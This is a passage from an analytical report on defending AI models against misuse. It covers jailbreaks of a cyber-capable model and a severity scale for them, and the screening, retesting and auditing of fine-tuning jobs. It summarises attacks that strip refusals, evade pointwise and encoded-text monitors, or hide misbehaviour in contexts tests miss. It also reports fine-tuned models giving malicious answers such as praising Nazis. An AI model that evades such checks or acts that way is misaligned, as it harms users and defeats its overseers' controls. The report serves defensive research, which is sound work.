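Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advises the Commerce Department on technology, read the Amazon report after Anthropic sent it to her. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour it described was ordinary defensive work, and that removing it would make the model worse at defence. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models of this class "are not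 uniquely good" at hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, and the order did not cover a comparable OpenAI product. Their support is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher about the safeguards. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he wrote that people had bypassed within days the guardrails that were supposed to prevent Fable's use for cyberattacks. He did not discuss how much an attacker would gain.

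The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic had good evidence that the demonstrated harm was slight, while officials were worried about what else the technique might unlock. The safeguards did fail in at least one respect, since Anthropic later listed exploit development among the activities that Fable's classifiers should block, though its first statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities. The attacker still appears to have gained little, because much weaker models could do the same. But the Amazon tests used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, so they could not show whether the bypass would also have worked for the difficult vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find.

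On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Fable returned on July 1, under what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce.

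The 99% figure covers one technique and does not measure how well the classifier performs against the next one. Still, Anthropic patched the safeguard in less than three weeks. Moussouris was right about the drawback, since the new classifier also interrupted more routine coding. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while their adversaries keep working.

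### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that developers and officials had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

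| Axis | What it measures | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for | It works across many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It works at the first or second try |
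| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, assessors rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop scoring. Otherwise, they add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or when no fix will be available soon. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

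A jailbreak's score on the first axis depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious. Today the same output would score zero, since every security scanner can detect the flaw.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for deciding which one to fix first, because blocking something that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. It is less suitable for judging overall danger. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them scores lower, even though attackers can now do more harm.

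The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If the company's comparison with other models is correct, Amazon's finding had no capability gain and would probably have been CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Officials might not have accepted this, because they disagreed with Anthropic about the capability gain. The comparison also takes time. The government acted the day after Jassy's call, but Anthropic did not publish its full results until 18 days after the order.

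## Screening fine-tuning jobs

The people who attacked Fable 5's classifiers could only write prompts. A customer of a fine-tuning service also supplies data that change the model's weights, so the provider has to screen the data as well as the requests. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would have reserved the fine-tuning of powerful models for large corporate contracts. The dispute is whether a provider can offer it more widely and still prevent misuse.

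### What providers offer and check

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but customers who still have access can use three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads requests with the desired answers. In direct preference optimisation, each request comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Both methods are available for the GPT-4.1 family. In reinforcement fine-tuning, available for the reasoning model o4-mini, the model writes its own answers during training and a grader scores them.

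How much a provider can find by checking the training data depends on the fine-tuning method. In supervised fine-tuning, the data file contains everything the model will imitate. In preference fine-tuning, a harmful answer marked as rejected teaches the model to avoid such answers, so a filter that ignores the marking will flag useful safety data. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its answers during training, so the provider also has to check those answers and the rule used to grade them.

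When a file fails Microsoft's data check, the company names the categories of harm, asks the customer to fix the data and doesn't charge for the job. A customer quotes OpenAI's rejection message in the forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. According to the message, the file either contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the customer's examples, so the fine-tuning service apparently uses a different check. A more precise message would make it easier for honest customers to repair their data, but dishonest customers could also use it to learn what the filter reacts to.

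OpenAI gave a commercial reason for closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses therefore require fine-tuning. NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same passage, which doesn't mention safety. OpenAI may also have been concerned about misuse, but shrinking demand is enough to explain the decision, so the closure isn't necessarily an admission that screening doesn't work.

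Other providers were still selling fine-tuning in May 2026. Sawers reports that business customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Customers can also fine-tune open-weight models themselves, with nobody screening the data, so OpenAI's withdrawal may leave some of its former customers with less supervision.

The choice of which model to offer for fine-tuning also limits the danger. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI will retire it and its fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027. Freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker who removes GPT-4.1's refusals probably gains little that a downloaded model wouldn't provide. The danger is harder to limit when a provider wants to sell fine-tuning of its best model.

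### Counting flags in a clean file

The simplest form of screening is per-example moderation, in which a classifier flags individual examples. The provider then needs a rule for deciding what to do with the whole file.

Rejecting every file that contains a flag would be unworkable. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples. In a clean file of 10,000 it will flag about ten, and the chance that it flags at least one is

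$$1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

Only about one honest job in 22,000 would pass. The provider has to base its rule on dataset-level statistics instead, such as the number or share of flags. If false flags are independent, the number in a clean file of $n$ examples follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of $k$ or more is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,0.001^{\,j}\,0.999^{\,n-j}.$$

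The provider can choose the smallest $k$ for which this chance is acceptably low. The table uses a limit of 0.2%.

| Examples in a clean file | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one | Flags that trigger rejection | Clean files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 2 | 0.12% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% | 4 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 21 | 0.16% |

The critical share falls from 4% of a small file to 0.21% of a large one, so no single percentage suits every job. A fixed count doesn't either, because a limit of 20 flags would be sensible for 10,000 examples but would let through a file of ten harmful ones. Ten examples is the minimum OpenAI accepts, and Qi and colleagues used that many to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

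Large files remain a problem even with the right threshold. If ten of the 10,000 examples are openly harmful and the filter catches 95% of them, it will flag about 19.5 examples on average, including false positives, and the file has only a 36% chance of rejection. Ten harmful examples may do less damage among 9,990 harmless ones than they did alone in Qi and colleagues' experiment. But a provider can avoid relying on this by removing the flagged examples and training on the rest. An honest customer would then lose about 0.1% of the data, and a malicious file like this one would keep an average of 0.5 harmful examples.

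Removing flagged examples doesn't work when the job depends on them. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a Microsoft job that failed because of 70 flags for violence. Her organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 70 flags would be normal only in a file of about 70,000 examples, but this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and in a file about violence they are far from independent.

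Checking which part of each example is flagged may help distinguish a customer training a classifier on violent text from an attacker. The classifier's training data have violent text in the requests and labels as the answers, whereas data that teach a model to help with violence have the harmful content in the answers. A provider could also set two thresholds, automatically rejecting jobs above the higher one and sending those between the two to human review. Review costs more and delays the job, but it lets the customer explain what the data are for.

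### Protecting the model during training

The provider runs the training, so it can also monitor the model as it changes. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 lost most of its refusals within six gradient steps. A provider that tested the model on a fixed set of harmful requests every few steps would notice such a collapse almost immediately, and could stop the job or return to earlier weights. Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first few tokens also acts during training, but it prevents the change instead of detecting it.

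Another option is to mix safety data into the job. The provider adds harmful requests $v_j$ with safe answers $r_j$ to the customer's examples, so that training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_j \log p(r_j \mid v_j;\ \theta+\Delta\theta).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the safe answers count. If it is too low, the customer's data still weaken the model's refusals, and if it is too high, the model may start refusing things the customer legitimately wants.

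Both options are well suited to accidental damage because neither requires the provider to decide whether a customer is honest. For example, Qi and colleagues saw a loss of refusals after training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, which contain nothing for a data filter to flag.

Both options can miss a determined attacker, because they depend on requests that the provider has thought of. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model can look harmless under evaluation and show dangerous abilities only under conditions that the attacker knows. Retesting the model after the job has the same weakness.

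### Why judging examples separately cannot suffice

Pointwise detection judges each training example or request without comparing it with others. In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed that this cannot be enough. They used OpenAI's live fine-tuning service to obtain answers to harmful multiple-choice questions, even though every training example and every later exchange was harmless by itself. Their attack also evaded an enhanced monitoring system they had built, which detected other fine-tuning attacks.

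When the harm lies in what a model learns from the examples together, a filter that judges each example separately can miss it. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because if each example could equally have come from an honest customer, a filter that blocks it will block honest customers too. Counting flagged examples doesn't help either, because the filter is right not to flag any of them individually.

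Davies and colleagues proved that dangerous knowledge can get past pointwise checks, but answering exam questions requires conveying far less than guiding someone through a long project. An answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, while a written laboratory procedure carries many thousands. Whether more capable models or more effort would close this gap is an open question, and a provider would be unwise to assume that they won't.

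Davies and colleagues recommend research on "multi-point" defences, which compare many examples or requests with one another. The quantitative research firm G-Research also mentions distributional methods in its review of the paper. These would judge a whole body of data by how it differs from what honest customers normally send. A provider could look for patterns within a training file, compare the file with the customer's later requests, or compare many of the fine-tuned model's replies with the original model's.

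A small calculation shows why comparison can reveal what no single example does. Suppose that some incidental detail takes one of two forms at random in honest data, but follows a fixed rule in a suspicious file. One example that fits the rule means nothing, because half of all honest examples fit it too. Twenty out of twenty would occur by luck about once in a million files. The provider doesn't know the rule in advance, so it may have to test a large number $M$ of candidates. The expected number that fit all $k$ examples by luck is

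$$M \cdot 2^{-k}.$$

With a million candidate rules and 20 examples, about one rule will fit each clean file by chance, on average. With 40 examples, a chance fit occurs in only about one in a million clean files. The number of examples needed to avoid chance fits therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, and a fine-tuning file usually has plenty of examples.

The calculation makes detection look easier than it is, for two reasons. An attacker can follow a rule that isn't among the candidates, or follow it only some of the time. Honest files also contain many rules, because customers fine-tune models to teach them rules. An insurer, for example, may want one style of letter for claimants and another for brokers. A multi-point defence therefore has to tell suspicious rules from wanted ones, which is much harder than detecting that a rule exists. The negative result shows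 that some comparison is necessary, but leaves open whether any comparison would be enough.

### How monitors performed on CIFR

The most encouraging evidence concerns a different group of attacks, in which customers encode harmful content to conceal it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to test defences against these attacks. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for legitimate purposes, including general question answering, protein research and learning from a stronger model's answers. They fine-tuned other copies on seven encodings, and each resulting model gave harmful answers in code. They tested how well four monitors recognised harmful requests to these models.

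The simplest monitor was OpenAI's moderation tool. The next was a separate Claude model, which Youstra and colleagues call a trusted monitor because the customer has had no influence on it. However, it hasn't learned the customer's code. The fine-tuned model has, so they also asked it to judge the requests sent to it, but a customer could train it to judge them wrongly. The last monitor was a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of the request.

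| Monitor | Harmful requests detected, four encodings used to train the probe | Harmful requests detected, three other encodings | Accuracy on models fine-tuned for honest purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool | 0% | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 80.7% to 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
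| Probe | 100% | 96.8% to 99.5% | 99.6% to 100% |

The last column combines harmless and openly harmful requests. The moderation tool failed almost completely on encoded requests, which shows how little a content filter can do with text it can't interpret. The two language models did well on most encodings, but each missed more than a tenth of the harmful requests in at least one encoding. They had been instructed to look for encoded messages, so a provider that hadn't expected such messages would probably have done worse.

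The probe performed best overall, and its results on three unfamiliar encodings are the most important. It detected 96.8% and 99.3% of harmful requests in the two encodings that resembled ones in its training data, and 99.5% in the third, which belonged to a new family. Every customer's fine-tuned model is slightly different, so a provider also needs a probe that works on models it wasn't trained on. Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned models, and it remained accurate on others.

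Researchers also found that information about harm is spread across the activations. After fitting a probe, they removed the information it had used and fitted another to the remainder. Accuracy barely fell over the first 100 rounds of this process. A provider could in principle run several probes that rely on different information, whereas a single probe may miss harm that appears only in the parts it doesn't read.

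It is less certain how far this carries over to a real service. When trained only on plain text, the probe generalised poorly to encoded requests, and adding a single family of encodings to its training data improved it dramatically. Its success on one new family of encodings is therefore weak evidence about attacks that don't use encoding. Youstra and colleagues didn't test it on the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues demonstrated, or on attackers who know about the probe and try to train the model to evade it. They used one base model, and they describe the probe's false-positive rate as low to moderate, which could mean many false alarms for a service with millions of requests.

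The benchmark also contains no harmless encoded requests to the maliciously fine-tuned models. A monitor that rejected all encoded text would get a perfect detection score, so the scores can't show whether the probe detects harm or just unusual text. The protein data are a partial check, since protein sequences look nothing like English and the probe performed well on them. For many providers the distinction may not matter, because few honest customers need to send encoded text.

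Screening gets harder as models become more capable. Youstra and colleagues found that the gap between how well Llama models reason in plain text and in encoded text shrinks as the models get larger. They had to drop two encodings that were too complex for the model to learn to give harmful answers in, but they expect future models to manage increasingly complex ones.

### What checks on replies still catch

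Defenders of fine-tuning services can reply that screening the training data doesn't have to be perfect. The provider keeps the weights, so every answer still passes through its systems, and an output classifier can block a harmful one regardless of why the model produced it.

This argument holds when the harmful answer is in plain language and on a subject that the classifier covers. It applies to customers who lost the refusals by accident and to crude attempts to remove them on purpose. It fails when no single answer looks harmful, so the result from Davies and colleagues matters beyond the training file. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* classes moderation during use as a pointwise method, along with data filters and tests of the finished model. Because all three judge one item at a time, they can miss the same attacks. The probes in CIFR do somewhat better than an ordinary output filter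 because they read the activations of a model that has learned the code.

The strongest published classifiers are also limited in coverage, because they concentrate on a few severe harms, while refusals apply to a wide range. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes classifiers introduced with GPT-5 and says that the company may currently restrict users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity. The models that customers can fine-tune are older than GPT-5. The guide also mentions safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but for details it refers developers to the tests that follow training. It doesn't make clear whether the newer classifiers also protect a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 during use.

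Some customers may also have weaker output filters by agreement. Ayala's organisation had approval to change Microsoft's content filters on deployed models, though not the check on training data. That is reasonable for a company that has to process violent text. But if such a customer's training data also weaken the model's refusals, both safeguards are weaker, and safety then depends heavily on how carefully the provider vetted the customer.

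### A test that could settle the dispute

A convincing test would use a current, highly capable model and the complete set of defences, including at least one that compares examples. Outside teams would know how the defences work and could submit any training data. To succeed, they would have to obtain long, usable answers, which experts would compare with those of an unprotected model. If all 300 independent attempts failed, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts by similarly skilled attackers would succeed.

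The same defences would have to process a large sample of real jobs from honest customers, including difficult cases such as moderation companies with violent data, security firms and biologists. Without those cases, a service could look safe just by rejecting difficult work. If the defences rejected few of these jobs and the attackers still failed, a provider could reasonably sell fine-tuning even of a model with shallow safety training. If attackers regularly got detailed answers past defences that compare examples, it would be better to adopt the restriction that Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested.

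## Testing models again after fine-tuning

A training file can pass a provider's checks and still produce a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than before. Providers therefore test the fine-tuned model as well. This test measures the model's behavior, so it can reveal damage whether the customer caused it by accident or on purpose.

### Refusals lost by accident

Qi and colleagues found that refusals weakened after training on ordinary instructions. They suggested that the model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something new, or that the fine-tuning examples may push it so far towards helpfulness that it becomes less cautious. They imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high-school students and assumes it will still refuse what it refused before.

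Even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, substantially reduced their safety, though less than training on harmful examples did. Fine-tuned models may still recognise harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that process sound but left their detection of harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that leads to a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but can be recovered.

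According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that their fine-tuned model is less safe. If so, few of them will look for the problem, and the only retest may be the provider's.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers harmless questions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a willingness to kill people. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

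The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Two comparison models showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. One was trained on secure code, the other on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a legitimate purpose. The cause therefore seems to be what the training answers imply about the assistant's intentions, not the faulty code alone.

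In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for data screening because subtle errors are the hardest to notice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively.

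Other results suggest that the effect is less general than these rates imply. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open-weight models twice on insecure code, and only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, while synthetic requests and answers based on the same documents did. The finding about human-written documents offers little reassurance to a fine-tuning service, because its training data usually consist of requests and answers.

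Emergent misalignment is probably a small risk for a customer with accurate data, but a provider can't check every answer in every file. A retest needs harmless questions as well as harmful requests, because a model may refuse all the harmful requests and still give a bored user dangerous suggestions.

### What a retest consists of

The provider first fixes a set $H$ of test prompts and has a judge, usually another language model, rate each reply. The rate of unsafe replies for a model with weights $\theta$ is

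$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge rates the reply to } x \text{ as unsafe}\big].$$

The provider measures this rate for the parent model and the fine-tuned one under the same conditions. The fine-tuned model's rate indicates what users will encounter, and the difference between the two shows how much fine-tuning changed the rate. A release rule can use both, for example by blocking any model whose rate exceeds 2% or is more than one percentage point above its parent's.

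OpenAI and Microsoft describe a simpler rule, with fixed thresholds and no comparison with the parent model. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of examples. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models the same way it tests its base models, and doesn't charge for a training run if the resulting model fails. It also offers a separate tool that evaluates a base model and a fine-tuned one side by side.

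The choice of parent model for comparison matters because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. If each of five successive jobs adds one percentage point of unsafe replies, every job stays within a limit of one point per job, but the last model's rate of unsafe replies is five points higher than the original's. The provider should therefore compare every model with the original.

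A pass also applies only to one version of the test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the same dataset and settings had first produced a model that passed and later produced one that failed. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. When a provider changes its test or forbids a new kind of use, models already in service have passed only the old test. The old result also does not apply if a customer moves to a new parent model. Neither company's guide mentions retesting models already in use, although the provider holds the weights and could do so with some additional computation.

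If a model fails, OpenAI suggests that the customer add training data for the failed categories. Stopping training earlier may also help, at least against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. But the last safe point came within a single pass through the data, and OpenAI saves versions of the model only at the end of a pass. So for GPT-4o they instead made each training step much smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

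### How many prompts are enough

If a model complies with a share $q$ of harmful prompts, the chance that $n$ independently chosen prompts reveal nothing is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a fine-tuned model's failure rate $q$ is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures is about 37% with 100 prompts and 5% with 300. As a rule of thumb, a provider needs about $3/q$ prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The 330 prompts in Qi and colleagues' benchmark are just enough to detect an overall rate of 1%, but if a single category has that rate, there is about a 74% chance that its 30 prompts will produce no failures. A category's failure rate would have to be about 10% for the provider to have a 95% chance of detecting it with 30 prompts.

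Detecting damage from fine-tuning takes more prompts when the parent model already complies with some harmful requests. Suppose the parent complies with 1% of harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model with 3%. On 300 prompts, the expected numbers of failures are three and nine. A rule that blocks any model with seven or more failures would wrongly block an unchanged model about 3% of the time and release the damaged one about 20% of the time. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 18 failures, both error rates fall below 2%.

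Sampling more answers to the same questions doesn't show how a model will answer different ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, which gives a precise rate for those eight. The fall from 20% to 6% in the original study shows that such a rate may be a poor guide to other questions. Results also depend on which model judges the answers. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 replies, the scores agreed only moderately. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, so they measure eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately.

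### Behaviour that the test doesn't trigger

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose that a model misbehaves only in a certain context, and then with probability $q$. If a share $\pi$ of the test prompts contains that context, the chance of missing the problem becomes

$$(1-\pi q)^n.$$

If $q = 20\%$ and one test prompt in a thousand contains the context, the provider needs about 15,000 prompts to detect the problem with 95% confidence. If no test prompt contains it, $\pi$ is zero and the test misses the problem, however large it is.

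Dubiński and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model can pass standard tests and still give misaligned answers when prompts resemble its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when an instruction asked for answers in a format that resembled code.

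A customer could accidentally produce a model that passes the standard test but misbehaves on prompts resembling its training data, since bad examples in a real training file are usually mixed with good ones. The possibility of such a model also casts doubt on retraining a misaligned model until it passes. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and the resulting model looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the original training data. The improvement is large enough to make the additional training worthwhile, but the standard test overstates how complete it is.

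Testers can examine the model's activations as well as its answers. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations, associated with toxic characters, that distinguished the misaligned models they studied from the aligned ones. This pattern sometimes grew stronger before the models' answers showed any misalignment. But they measured it on ordinary test prompts, so measuring it may also miss a problem that appears only in another context.

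### An agent that investigates each job

The training file often contains the missing context. Someone who had read the fish recipes could have thought to ask about fishing. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this work to an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and can use software tools. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training examples, question the original and fine-tuned models, run the 330 prompts from Qi and colleagues' benchmark, and adapt those prompts to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

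The researchers tested the auditor on five harmless jobs and eight attacks from the literature, all of which got past basic content moderation. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often audits of malicious jobs ended in an alarm, at thresholds set for different false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
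|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful prompts adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The test in the first row is close to an ordinary retest, and it misses about four in five attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adapting the prompts to the data more than doubles the detection rate. The auditor learned some codes from the training examples and then questioned the fine-tuned model in code, which is impossible with a fixed set of plain-language prompts.

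The best detection rate, 56.2%, is less reliable than it looks. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. Raising the threshold to avoid it would reduce detection with all tools to 6.2%. Egler and colleagues got steadier results by having a lead auditor review ten simple audits and investigate further, which detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives.

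Even an actual false-positive rate of 1% would be too high for automatic bans if malicious jobs are rare, because most alarms would then be false. Some of these false alarms would still reveal weakened refusals. The model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and the auditor also noticed weakened refusals after training on Alpaca. Such alarms count as errors in the experiment because the customer meant no harm, but a provider deciding whether to release the model might want them. But a very persistent auditor can eventually jailbreak an ordinary model and wrongly blame the fine-tuning.

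The auditor's performance also varied widely between attacks, and was worst when another, misaligned model had generated the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that such data can pass on misalignment even after filtering. An auditor may therefore find nothing in the file to follow up. Attackers would choose the methods it detects least often. Egler and colleagues also expect that some attackers could write training examples that distract or manipulate the auditor, although their own attempts at distraction failed. They could not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 as the auditor because its safeguards made it refuse to work with dangerous or encoded material. A provider would have to exempt its own auditor from such safeguards.

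An audit limited to reading the data and questioning both models takes several minutes and costs about $1. That is less than 1% of the $120 that Egler and colleagues paid for an average fine-tuning job, but at least five times the price of the ten-example job that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for under $0.20. Ten such audits with a lead auditor would cost over $10. A provider could recover the cost of auditing with a minimum charge per job, which would matter little to a business with one large job but more to a customer who tries many small variations.

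The $1 audit catches only 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and the more capable versions cost more. If providers used it as a first filter, as they do with classifiers, it would miss about 60% of attacks even at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless jobs. The missed attacks would never reach the more expensive audit.

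## Vetting customers

A provider that knows who its customers are has information that a classifier lacks when it checks a single request. People disagree about whether this information can replace checking the requests themselves.

Suppose that for every criminal who asks a model for an exploit, 1,000 people ask for legitimate reasons. If vetting and the wording of the request are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that a vetted customer's request is malicious are

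$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{P(\text{request}\mid\text{criminal})}{P(\text{request}\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{passes vetting}\mid\text{criminal})}{P(\text{passes vetting}\mid\text{honest})}.$$

When criminals and defenders are equally likely to send a request, the middle factor is 1, and reading the request more carefully doesn't help. If 90% of honest applicants and 9% of criminals pass the vetting, the last factor is 0.1, and the odds that the customer is a criminal fall to 1 to 10,000. But if a vetted customer asks for something that criminals are 1,000 times as likely to want, the odds rise to 1 to 10. Vetting can replace a judgement about the request when honest and criminal requests look alike, but it is a poor reason to ignore a plainly harmful request.

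### What each check establishes

Requiring a payment card does little to make a ban last, because a banned customer can return with another card. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions that people who copy models by distillation often use thousands of fake accounts.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals access to Claude models with fewer blocks on cybersecurity work. According to its applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation must supply its legal name, address and business registration number. These details show that a registered business exists, but not that it does the work it describes.

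Individuals who apply to the CVP need an original passport, driving licence or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Tying the account to a person makes it harder to return after a ban, which matters because Greenblatt and Shlegeris's 99.4% chance of detection assumes one identity per attacker. But an identity check at sign-up can't establish what the person intends or who is using the account a month later. A login that is hard to steal helps with the second problem. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1, 2026, individuals in OpenAI's program have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or go back to ordinary access.

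Professional credentials show that an applicant can do the work. To join the CVP's middle tier, which allows simulated attacks, a testing firm can present an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. None of this proves good intentions, and a skilled criminal is more dangerous than an unskilled one, but a well-known firm would risk its reputation by misusing its access.

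The legal terms on OpenAI's application form for organisations make the applicant's answers part of the agreement, so a false answer is a breach of contract. That should deter an established company, but it means little to someone who applied under a false name.

The last level concerns the customer's own security. For the CVP's two higher tiers, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outbound network traffic. These measures are meant to keep thieves and disloyal employees from using an honest customer's access. However, Anthropic would need an inspection or an independent audit to know whether the customer has them in place.

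### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs

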